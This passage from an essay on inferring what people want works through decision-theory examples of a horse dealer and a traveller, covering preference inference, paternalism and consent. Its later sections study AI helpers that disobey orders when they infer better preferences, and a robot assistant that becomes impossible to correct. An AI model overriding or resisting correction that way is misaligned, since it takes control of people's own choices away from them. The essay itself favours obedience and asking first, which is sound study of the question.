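The program could find temptation because Evans and colleagues had included it among the possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could work out without such help. They wrote about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any observer. They assumed that the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

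To explain this behaviour, the observer needs a goal and a *planner*, which is their word for whatever turns the person's goal into actions, well or badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any goal whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces this behaviour regardless of the goal. They then described three pairs that fit the same choices perfectly. Applied to Alice, they are:

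| | Her goal | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R*: one point for whatever she in fact does in each situation, none for anything else | She takes the action with the most points |
| Perverse | −*R*: minus one point for whatever she in fact does, none for anything else | She takes the action with the fewest points |
| Indifferent | Every action is worth nothing | She follows a fixed rule that lists what to do in each situation |

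All three pairs correctly predict that Alice will set off for the café and then stop for a doughnut. They also make the same predictions about everything else she will ever do, so watching her for longer or in new places won't show which pair is right. But each pair implies a different way to help her. If she is rational, a helper should make it easier for her to do what she does. If she is perverse, the helper should always try to stop her, and if she is indifferent, the helper needn't do anything.

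All three sound absurd, and scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits the facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. Any explanation has to reproduce all of Alice's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of such a description and a few extra instructions, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be.

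We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If we take any sensible account of Alice and reverse both her goal and how she pursues it, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, since it adds only two minus signs.

The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which foods tempt Alice, how strongly and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't claim to prove it. One of their examples is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's mistakes would have to include the size of that difference. Their results on simplicity assume a programming language that can express basic operations briefly, since in a contrived language anything can be short.

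The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably well. Observation can't supply these, but people must share many of them, because they often agree about when someone is making a mistake. One such assumption is revealed preference, that people choose what is best by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it is often a fair approximation. Evans and colleagues assumed instead that people go wrong through temptation, false beliefs and random error. Allcott and colleagues assumed that a plan made in advance counts for more than an impulse.

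Asking Alice what she wanted doesn't completely avoid the problem, because talking is also behaviour, and a perverse Alice would say the opposite of what she meant. To learn anything from her answer, we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. But this assumption is modest, and ordinary trade depends on it. The theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for a company that claims its data alone show what users want than for a carriage maker who watches his customers and then asks them about what he saw.

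Franklin, Ashton, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour can create preferences as well as express them, which makes it harder to infer what people value. If a company recommends scandals to someone for a year because she once clicked on one, she may develop a taste for them, making the company's first guess correct. The researchers also argue that an observer has to consider people's preferences about their own preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, so it may be wrong to serve the preferences they would have after calm reflection.

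### Is there an error-free chooser to find?

Even with the right assumptions about people's mistakes, correcting for those mistakes may not leave a complete set of preferences. Economists who study such mistakes often try to work out what a person would have chosen without them, and use that as the measure of what is good for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

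In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. When the experimenters first gave students the mug and then offered to buy it back, the median was $7.12. Either way, the students would go home with a mug or with money, so the difference looks irrational. But the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

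They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. In that case, correcting all of Joe's errors would not uncover a hidden preference for either.

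This argument is persuasive about Joe, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for identical electricity are making a mistake. They also allow that it may be reasonable to describe a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as having two conflicting systems. People who pay for a limit on their own phone use seem closer to that drug user than to Joe, because by asking and paying for the limit they have told the builder which of their choices they regret.

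Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016), questioning whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis and whether the evidence for them is as thin as his critics say. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that his reply also relied on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to do without one by arguing that purification needs only a standard for whether someone's preferences fit together, not a flawless process of reasoning inside her head. That may remove the need for an inner agent, but a standard of consistency can show that the two prices for the mug clash without showing which one to give up.

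The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a method that relies more directly on choices. They set aside any choice made when a person couldn't attend to the options, process the information or carry out what she intended. If her remaining choices between two things agree, they respect those choices. If the choices conflict, they leave the two things unranked. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that this method survives the criticism if economists rethink its moral basis. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) also defends the field. Sugden (2021) was not persuaded and maintained that most work of this kind still depends on an inner agent with no grounding in psychology.

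Bernheim and Rangel's method lets a builder call a choice a mistake where he has evidence of one and admit ignorance elsewhere. But he still has to decide which choices to set aside, and that takes the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described. Infante and colleagues discuss a study in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks. One person might say that hunger had clouded their judgement, and another that it had reminded them what being hungry is like.

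The manager of Joe's cafeteria has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front. If Joe has no settled preference between them, she can't tell from his past lunches which to put there, but she can ask him which he would like to see first.

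## When does acting on an inferred preference become paternalism?

Suppose the horse breeder has asked the traveller about her road, her budget and her family, and has correctly concluded that she would be happier with a car. He could tell her so, refuse to sell her a horse, or take her money and deliver a car. Being right about what she would value doesn't make the three acts equally acceptable. Whether any of them is paternalistic depends partly on the definition of paternalism, which philosophers disagree about.

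### Interference or substitution

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that a person acts paternalistically towards someone if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, by action or omission, without her consent, and only because he thinks doing so will improve her welfare or promote her "interests, values, or good". Because the definition includes her values, it can apply to a builder even when he is promoting a user's values and not his own. *Internal and External Paternalism* likewise allows that the good a paternalist promotes may be what the person's "true or ideal self" would value.

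Seana Shiffrin proposed a different definition in 2000, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*. On her account, a paternalist aims to affect another person or something within her legitimate sphere of agency. He substitutes his own judgement or agency for hers, in a matter that concerns her interests or is legitimately hers to control, because he thinks his is better. This can be paternalism even if it neither restricts her liberty nor aims at her good. Suppose the traveller orders a buggy for her brother, and the maker builds a different one because he doubts that she knows what suits her brother. On Shiffrin's definition, the maker treats the traveller paternalistically, even though he is acting for her brother's good.

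The two definitions can be compared on four things a seller might do because he thinks a car, or a slower buggy, would be better for the traveller:

| What the seller does | Dworkin | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a car beside the horse | Not paternalistic: she has one more option | Not paternalistic: she still decides |
| Sells only cars | Probably not, if she has no claim to a horse from him and can buy one elsewhere | Paternalistic, if he dropped horses because he distrusts her judgement |
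| Secretly fits her buggy with a device that limits its speed | Paternalistic: he restricts her without her knowledge | Paternalistic: her speed is hers to decide |
| Delivers a car after she has heard the facts and refused one | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |

The two definitions differ on whether selling only cars is paternalistic. Dworkin considers a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to another, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so Dworkin finds it hard to say what the father has interfered with. In a similar example from Groll, Fatima ignores her doctors' warnings that loud concerts may destroy her hearing. She can reach tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. Many people would call this paternalistic, though the car is his. A seller who stops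 stocking horses for his customers' own good is in much the same position as Rob. If he stopped because horses were unprofitable, he isn't a paternalist on either definition, although his customers still can't buy a horse from him.

I think Shiffrin's definition better explains why a customer might feel insulted by the seller's concern, while Dworkin's better shows how much she has lost, which is very little if another breeder lives down the road.

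Not every undisclosed decision is paternalistic, either. A buggy maker who switches to a stronger glue without mentioning it hasn't made a decision the traveller needed to make herself. The speed limiter is different because it changes what she can do with the buggy, and she can't object to it if she doesn't know about it. Dworkin's consent condition covers people who don't know what someone is doing to them.

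Some writers would call even the offer of a car paternalistic. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, calls a satellite navigation device paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to give the driver a better route to her chosen destination than she would find herself. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that on this view a road atlas, a car mechanic and a gardener would all be paternalistic, and the concept would lose "any useful meaning". Sugden seems right, since the driver asked for directions and can ignore them.

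### Berlin's warning

In his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin famously warned about people who claim to know what others really want. He distinguished two ideas of freedom, which he later summarized in a television interview printed in Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*. People are free in the "negative" sense if others leave them to live their own lives, and in the "positive" sense if they govern themselves and other people don't push them around.

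In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin traced how people had turned the wish to govern oneself into an excuse for tyranny. Someone who resists a craving may feel that a higher part of herself has mastered a lower one, and may call the higher part her real self. Another person can then claim to know what this real self wants. Berlin accepted that one person may know another's good better than she does, and that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce her for a goal she would share if she were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim, which he called a "monstrous impersonation", that she has in some sense already chosen what she would choose if she were wiser, so nobody is coercing her.

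The breeder would make the same mistake if he reasoned that because the traveller would want a car if she knew more, she really wants one now, and he is only carrying out her wishes by delivering it. He may be right that she would want a car if she knew more. But once he concludes that she already wants one, he can dismiss every protest as coming from the self that doesn't know what it wants. Railton's ideal-advisor account doesn't commit anyone to this reasoning, since a car can be good for her even though she has refused one.

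Berlin was thinking of states, churches and political movements. He defined coercion as other people deliberately interfering where a person could otherwise act, and most builders don't do that. A breeder who recommends a car may be condescending or wrong, but the traveller can walk out. Berlin's warning about coercion therefore doesn't apply to the ordinary builder who offers something and accepts a refusal.

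The charge of coercion does apply to builders whose customers have nowhere else to go. Describing the liberal view he found in Mill, Berlin wrote that it is wrong to block before a person "every door but one", however noble the prospect beyond it and however kind the motive. Ford could not do this even when the Model T led the market, because buyers who disliked it could go to General Motors. But London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that as job advertisements move online, a firm that controls access to them could demand private information from applicants by threatening to lock them out. That would be coercion for the firm's benefit. If the same firm hid all the dangerous jobs from an applicant because it had inferred that she wouldn't really want one, it would be coercing her in the name of her own wishes.

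Builders can also influence people without removing any options. Berlin condemned deceiving people, or manipulating them towards goals they may not see, even for their own benefit, because it treats them as objects without wills. A hidden default, which is what people get if they do nothing, can work like this. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject it and it would stop working. By this test, many defaults would not limit autonomy. He cites a study of choices about end-of-life care in which a default was just as effective when the researchers told people they had set it because defaults usually work. That removes one excuse for secrecy, but it doesn't show that people agree with the default, since some may keep it because they can't be bothered to change it.

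### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend *nudges*, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. They propose that nudges meant for people's own good should make them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein accepts that such nudges are paternalistic and sees this standard as a way to constrain them. He doesn't treat it as an absolute limit on policy, since in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he also accepts some mandates, such as seat-belt laws.

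The standard works well when a nudge helps people reach a goal they are already trying to reach. Sunstein imagines Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. He also imagines Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Gruesome pictures on the packets finally make Ted quit, and he is glad they did.

But Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that Thaler and Sunstein apply their phrase "as judged by themselves" to many people who aren't like this. He describes Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years in the belief that he is eating sensibly. A nudge towards salad might save him from a heart attack, but it wouldn't make him better off by his own judgement at the time, because he thinks his diet is fine. Saying that he would judge differently if he made no errors appeals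 to a purified Bill, whose preferences an expert has to supply. Sugden's complaint is that this argument is paternalistic and that the phrase makes it sound as if Bill had agreed. He doesn't say that nudging Bill would be wrong.

How often the standard applies therefore depends on how many people see their own behaviour as a lapse, as Ted does. Sugden guessed that fewer people do than behavioural economists think. He imagined asking a woman called Jane why she usually chooses cream cake over fruit. She might admit that she can't resist the cake, but she might also say that she doesn't want to live to be very old, that experts keep changing their advice, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions.

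Sunstein answered by asking about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden objected that the question covered every part of life and any problem, large or small, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He thought a better test was whether people use devices that restrain them. He cited the "panic button" of a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues is such a test, and its results support Sunstein, since most participants chose to keep limits on their use. So lapses that people acknowledge may be common with phones and rarer with cake, and a builder can't assume that his users want help resisting his product.

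### Would she have agreed?

A builder who can't show that the user agreed to something may argue that she would have. Dworkin describes a general version of this defence, in which interference is justified if everyone would accept it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people who know they tend to neglect the future might agree to a law requiring them to wear seat belts.

But someone has to decide what knowledge and motivation are suitable. A breeder who likes speed may imagine a better-informed traveller who likes it too, and conclude that she agrees with him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Likewise, the breeder doesn't have the traveller's permission just because he correctly predicts that she would say yes.

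Still, hypothetical consent can matter. In a 2017 article on the subject, David Enoch distinguished two concerns about autonomy, *sovereignty*, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and *non-alienation*, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. What a person would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation even if she never gave her consent. Suppose a doctor knows that an unconscious patient is a devout Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The doctor has a reason not to give him one, even though the patient can't exercise his sovereignty by refusing. If the patient wakes up, the doctor has to ask him. A builder who relies on what users would have said is usually avoiding asking them, even though he could.

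London and Heidari make this limit explicit in their conditions for justified paternalism, most of which they take from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly boards a downtown train. The other drags him off it. London and Heidari think this is justified because the friend knows what the passenger would choose if he were paying attention, the passenger doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate. Injuring him or stopping the whole train would not be proportionate.

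The time limit matters as much here as at Mill's unsafe bridge. A builder who spends months designing a product can hardly claim he had no time to explain it. London and Heidari also expect such cases to be rare, because people are often wrong about one another's values. Their more promising examples involve actual consent. A man who knows he sends regrettable messages when drunk might install software that stops him. He may resent it while drunk, but he chose the restriction while sober, so nobody had to guess what he would have agreed to.

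### Evidence and authority

In a 2012 article, *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll argued that someone can do what a person wants, because that person wants it, and still fail to respect that person's will. On this view, a builder may fail to respect users' wills even if he gives great weight to what they say.

A breeder might always give customers the horse they ask for because he has noticed that people are happier when they get their way. He treats a customer's request as evidence about her welfare and as a cause of it. If a survey convinced him that cars made customers happier, he would deliver a car to someone who asked for a horse. A second breeder supplies the horse because the decision is the customer's, and only he recognizes her authority to make it. Groll argues that a competent adult's will should settle questions about her own good, not just weigh heavily in someone else's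 calculation.

In his later paper, Groll describes this as a right. He argues that competent adults are entitled to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorize someone else. This explains what is wrong with Rob hiding his own keys. Groll doesn't want to condemn surprise parties or gifts to charity, so he allows that people often authorize kindness implicitly. A donor to Oxfam, for instance, normally assumes that the recipients want the help.

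Implicit authorization still requires builders to infer preferences. A builder who adds a feature nobody requested has to judge whether users would welcome it, and he can be wrong. Groll's view also gives little guidance when a person's will is divided, such as when someone sets a one-hour limit on Sunday and resents it on Thursday. And because the right he describes concerns people who act only or overridingly for another's good, a seller with a large enough profit motive might not violate it. But a company that withholds horses half from concern and half from greed hardly deserves to be judged more favorably than one that acts from concern alone. Groll is right about who has authority over the choice of horse, but his account leaves open how to tell what someone has authorized when she has said nothing or has said two different things.

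### Approval after the fact

Perhaps the traveller's later approval settles the matter. The breeder delivers a car she didn't order, and a year later she says she would never go back to a horse. Her approval has an advantage over hypothetical consent because she actually gives it, after owning the car. In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin suggested thinking of parents' authority similarly, as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions.

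But people may approve of the car because they were given it. Sunstein illustrates the problem with Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she prefers. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, and she prefers that one. She says she is better off with whichever plan she gets, so her approval can't show which one her employer should have chosen. Sunstein concedes this, and thinks a planner must then investigate directly which plan is better for her, or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The standard still rules out plans she would dislike.

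A user's approval is weaker evidence that the builder chose well when she would probably have approved of a bad choice too. Suppose the breeder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a car suits the traveller, by the standards she had when she ordered the horse. If 90 per cent of people whom cars suit come to approve of them, and only 30 per cent of people whom cars don't suit do, her approval should raise his estimate to 75 per cent. But if people get used to whatever they own, so that 80 per cent of those whom cars don't suit also approve, his estimate should rise only to 53 per cent. A company can test for this adaptation by randomly assigning users different defaults. If each group prefers the default it was given, the company has learned that people adapt, but not which default is better.

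Approval may also be brief. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content with his decision either way. Sugden imagines Thomas reading a website shortly before surgery that presents the risks the other way. Thomas might then wish he had chosen differently. A company that surveys its customers the day after a purchase may be measuring how well it described the product.

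Even lasting approval can come from a person whose values have changed. Suppose that in 1900 the traveller enjoys stopping to talk to the neighbours she meets on the road. After five years of driving, she has taken a job thirty miles away, rarely sees the neighbours and doesn't miss them. She thinks her old life was narrow. She would have been dismayed to hear this when she ordered the horse, yet she isn't mistaken about any fact at either time.

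The breeder would naturally prefer the verdict the woman gives later, as a motorist. But if her earlier values also count, as Pettigrew thinks, her later approval can't simply cancel her earlier objection. Pettigrew, though, writes about people choosing for themselves. The woman may decide to become someone who cares less about her neighbours, but if the breeder makes that decision for her, he is also choosing who will later judge it. If she had got the horse, five years would have changed her differently, and she might have been just as sure that she was better off without a car.

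Some approvals that a builder has helped to produce should still count, because people's standards also change when they learn something. Nobody thinks a music teacher has wronged a willing pupil who comes to love Bach. Similarly, in Sunstein's example, Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings persuade him to stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His new view rests on a danger he can check for himself, whereas Mary has learned nothing about health plans by being enrolled in one. If the warnings had frightened Jonathan with a false statistic, his approval would count for no more than hers.

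A builder can therefore trust a user's approval more if she knows what he did and how it influenced her, and if she could still go back without much trouble. It also helps if she can explain her approval partly by what she cared about before. A traveller who says she now visits her sister every Sunday, as she had always wanted to, gives the breeder better evidence than one who says everybody drives these days. A lack of complaints shows little, since unhappy users may have left or, like Susan, kept quiet.

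None of this gives the breeder permission retrospectively. If he borrows the traveller's buggy without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him or decided there is nothing to forgive, but he took it without knowing she would. Likewise, sincere and well-informed gratitude for the car would show that he guessed well, but he would still have risked her money and her way of life without her agreement.

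### Safety before privacy

London and Heidari describe a case in which a helper can know a lot about what a person values and still go wrong. Someone worried about an older relative's health and safety buys an AI system that monitors her and reports important events. Suppose the buyer is a daughter who puts her mother's safety ahead of her mother's privacy. If the mother cares more about being able to do things without her daughter knowing, the system serves the daughter's idea of what is good for her mother.

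The daughter might reply that her mother also wants to be safe, and that the monitor is only a means to that end. Dworkin distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which interferes with the means people choose when those are likely to defeat their own ends, from *strong* paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. A weak paternalist may make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he prefers safety to convenience, but only a strong paternalist would make him wear one if he prefers the wind in his hair to being safer. The mother resembles the motorcyclist who prefers the wind. She wants safety, but not enough to accept the monitor, and how much she is willing to give up for safety is part of what she values.

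London and Heidari's formal model can represent this because it doesn't reduce a person's values to a single score. Let *Q* be the ways of living open to her before someone intervenes, and *Q*′ those open to her afterwards. Her values, *v*, rate each way of living on several scales, and *M* contains the ones that no other option beats, meaning that no other is at least as good on every scale and better on one. They hold that an intervention is permissible only if

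for every *b* in *M*, there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ that *v* rates at least as highly on every scale.

Suppose the mother would rate three arrangements as follows, out of 10. (London and Heidari warn against taking such crude numbers as a real measure of anyone's life.)

| Living at home with | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 9 | 4 |
| Full monitoring | 3 | 8 |
| An alarm button that she presses herself | 9 | 7 |

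At first the mother can choose between no device and full monitoring, and neither beats the other. If her daughter makes monitoring compulsory, the mother loses the option of having no device and has no other option that gives her as much privacy, so the intervention is impermissible. The daughter can't justify it by adding up the scores, even if she thinks four extra points of safety are worth six of privacy.

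Now suppose the daughter gives her mother the alarm button and takes away the option of having no device, while leaving full monitoring available. This meets the condition, because the button is at least as good as no device on both scales. But nobody has asked the mother. She may hate wearing something that reminds her of her age, and the ratings left that out. London and Heidari treat their condition as necessary, not sufficient, and their rules for justified paternalism would also require that there was no way to explain the button to her first. Groll's argument shows why this matters, since someone else can make the decision even when every number in the table comes from her values.

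Asking the mother may not be enough either if she isn't free to refuse. London and Heidari note that she may depend on the person who wants to monitor her. Her daughter might coerce her into agreeing by hinting that she will stop helping unless the system stays, or deceive her by hiding how much it records. The system's makers may never see this, because the daughter is their customer and may be delighted with it. The case would also be different if dementia had left the mother unable to understand the risk of a fall, since Groll's right belongs to people competent to decide.

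If she is competent, the monitor's makers can learn from her habits that she values both safety and privacy, and even predict quite well how she would trade one against the other on a given evening. They serve her values as long as she can correct that prediction and the system then does as she says. If they treat the prediction as a reason to discount her answer, they are replacing her values, even though they learned everything in it from her. So if she switches the monitor off while a friend is visiting, it should stay off until she turns it back on, even though she might fall in the meantime without anyone knowing.

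## When should a builder comply, ask, offer or refuse?

Suppose the traveller asks for a faster horse, and the dealer sells both horses and cars. From what he knows of her, he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would value a car more. If a car would suit her better, say it is worth 10 to her, in arbitrary units, and the horse 4. If the horse would suit her better, it is worth 6, and a car she can't mend or easily resell is worth −5. The dealer can deliver the horse, deliver the car without asking, or describe both and ask her to choose, which takes time and patience worth 1 to her.

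| | Car suits her better (70%) | Horse suits her better (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the horse | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Deliver the car unasked | 10 | −5 | 5.5 |
| Ask, then deliver what she chooses | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |

If her answer is reliable, asking is clearly best. If he can't ask, delivering a car she didn't order has the higher average payoff under these numbers, but this depends on how sure he is that it suits her better. If *p* is the probability that it does, the horse yields 6 − 2*p* on average and the unrequested car 15*p* − 5, so the car is better only when *p* is above about 65 per cent. Relatives who predicted patients' wishes were right 68 per cent of the time, which would barely be enough.

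Asking yields 5 + 4*p*. That beats the horse when *p* is above 17 per cent and the unasked car when *p* is below 91 per cent, so he should ask between those values. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes the same two-threshold pattern for software that offers help uninvited. His program, LookOut, reads an email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. It does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, asks if it is between the two, and fills in an appointment if it is above the upper one.

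The thresholds depend on how much an unwanted action or a question would bother the person. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. The dealer's customer is standing in front of him, and the inconvenience to her of a question may be only 0.1. If so, he should ask unless he is at least 99 per cent sure.

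### If her answer might be wrong

Now suppose she gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever vehicle would suit her, and the dealer delivers what she names. Asking then yields

0.7 × (4 + 6*q*) + 0.3 × (11*q* − 5) − 1 = 0.3 + 7.5*q*

This beats providing the car unasked only if *q* is above about 0.69. If asking were no trouble, 0.56 would be enough. A dealer who has already asked should therefore act on the answer even when *q* is between 0.56 and 0.69, where asking would not have been worth the trouble.

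The faster-horses saying is a claim that *q* is low. In the extreme case, everybody asks for a horse, even those a car would suit better. The dealer would then learn nothing from their answers, and asking would yield 3.6, which is less than delivering a horse without asking. But the saying implies that people err only towards what they know. If everyone who is better off with a horse asks for one, the dealer does better by asking than by delivering a car without asking, as long as at least 46 per cent of the others name the car.

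People can also err in the other direction. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006) describes a study in which 66 per cent of people choosing in a store preferred the model with the most features. In a later study, people tried out virtual video players, and 56 per cent preferred a simpler one. If the two groups were alike, at least 22 people in every 100 would have changed their answer after using the product. If the later answer is the right one, *q* was at most 0.78 before use. *Test-drive* (2007) reports a similar finding by Rebecca Hamilton and Debora Viana Thompson, whose participants came to prefer whichever product was easiest to use. The researchers suggest that people think more concretely about a product once they have used it.

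A trial or prototype can therefore raise *q*. In the dealer's case, each extra unit of cost is worthwhile only if it raises *q* by at least 0.13. If a week with a borrowed car costs 1 more than a conversation and raises *q* from 0.7 to 0.95, the average rises from about 5.6 to 6.4.

An easier way to raise *q* is to ask better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied programs that repair software from incomplete reports of a fault. Users could usually answer questions about things they could see, such as which version they were running, but not about the software's internal workings. The share of faults repaired rose from 22.4 per cent with no questions to 36.8 per cent with a program trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer. Without the training on whether users could answer, it was only 24.4 per cent. The users were simulated, but the advice also suits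 the dealer, because the traveller can tell him how long her trip takes but probably not how much horsepower she needs.

### The obedient helper and the inferring one

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when a helper faces this choice repeatedly. Suppose the traveller keeps several horses at a stable and orders one each morning. In the model, a horse's value to her is the sum of its features, such as speed and comfort, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. She knows the weights, but the stable hand doesn't. She usually orders the best horse but sometimes makes a mistake, and large mistakes are less likely than small ones. The stable hand estimates her weights from all her orders so far, then sends the horse with the highest estimated value, even if she ordered another.

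Milli and colleagues proved that a helper who makes the best use of a person's orders will on average do at least as well as one who always obeys, provided his assumptions are correct. This is because he can still obey her, and he departs from an order only when he expects to do better. If she never makes mistakes, he always obeys. Otherwise he gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run he follows her orders only when they are the best ones. The more often she makes mistakes, the more he can eventually gain, but the longer he takes to learn what she wants.

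They then ran simulations in which the helper had the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant ones, he still did better than an obedient helper, and he obeyed more often than he would have with the correct list. When the list left out something the person cared about, he obeyed too little and could do worse than an obedient helper. Suppose the traveller sometimes brings her son, and on those trips she orders the old mare because the mare is gentle. The stable hand has never thought about gentleness. He sees that the bay is faster and more comfortable, so he assumes each order for the mare is a mistake and sends the bay.

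One remedy is for the helper to obey for a while and check whether the orders make sense to it. In the simulations, it followed the first ten orders and counted how often it would have chosen the same option based on that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, it was probably missing something and should keep obeying. This check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

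Their result gives limited support for overriding the traveller, because the model assumes that her slips are random and so tend to cancel out over many orders. A traveller who always asks for a horse because she has never considered a car repeats the same mistake, and a helper who expects random slips would conclude that she prefers horses. He would need evidence besides her orders to infer otherwise.

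### A helper who can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed how a helper that infers what a person wants can become impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. One possible shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person and the robot will each add one block, but only the person knows which shape she wants.

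She wants the first shape, so she puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape could have started with either the side or the top, so the robot treats her move as doubling the odds of the first shape. If it gave the second shape a probability above two-thirds beforehand, it still rates that shape as more likely and completes it by putting a block on top. Her only other move was to put her own block on top, and the robot would then have put one at the side and completed the same wrong shape.

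Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she knows that the robot is watching and wants the second shape, she has a reason to show it by starting with the top. If she places a block at the side instead, the robot infers that she wants the first shape, no matter how likely it had rated the second. Their proof covers only some kinds of task and assumes a perfectly rational person, but they argue that this approach makes a robot more responsive even when its model of the person is inaccurate.

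A dealer convinced that everyone needs a car can make the same mistake as the first robot. If the traveller asks for a faster horse, he concludes that she cares about speed, and if she hesitates over the car, he assumes it's because cars are unfamiliar to her. He should decide before the conversation which answers from her would change his mind.

### What to do, in order

These results suggest the following steps for a builder who suspects that a user would value something other than what she requested:

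1. Find the purpose, and do it early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the work. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78 per cent of the time in at least one of three attempts, almost as often as those that knew it from the start. Halfway through, the figure was 44 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for agents that never learned it. Details about where to find data stayed useful for longer.
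2. State the inference. The dealer might say, "You want to be home before school ends, and I think a car would manage that in most weather." She can then tell him that he has the wrong idea, or that he has forgotten the river road. He should also mention the car's drawbacks, and that he earns more on cars if he does.
3. Offer B beside A, with the price of each, and make A no harder to get. She may have a reason for preferring the horse that she can't easily explain, and this way she doesn't have to.
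4. Prefer choices she can reverse. The dealer could lend her the car for a month before she sells her mare, or fit a part that she can remove.
5. Check again after use. She now knows things that neither of them knew at the sale, and her answer may help the next customer as well.

For a small purchase, the first three steps may take one sentence: "This lamp blows out at a trot; that one doesn't, but it costs a dollar more."

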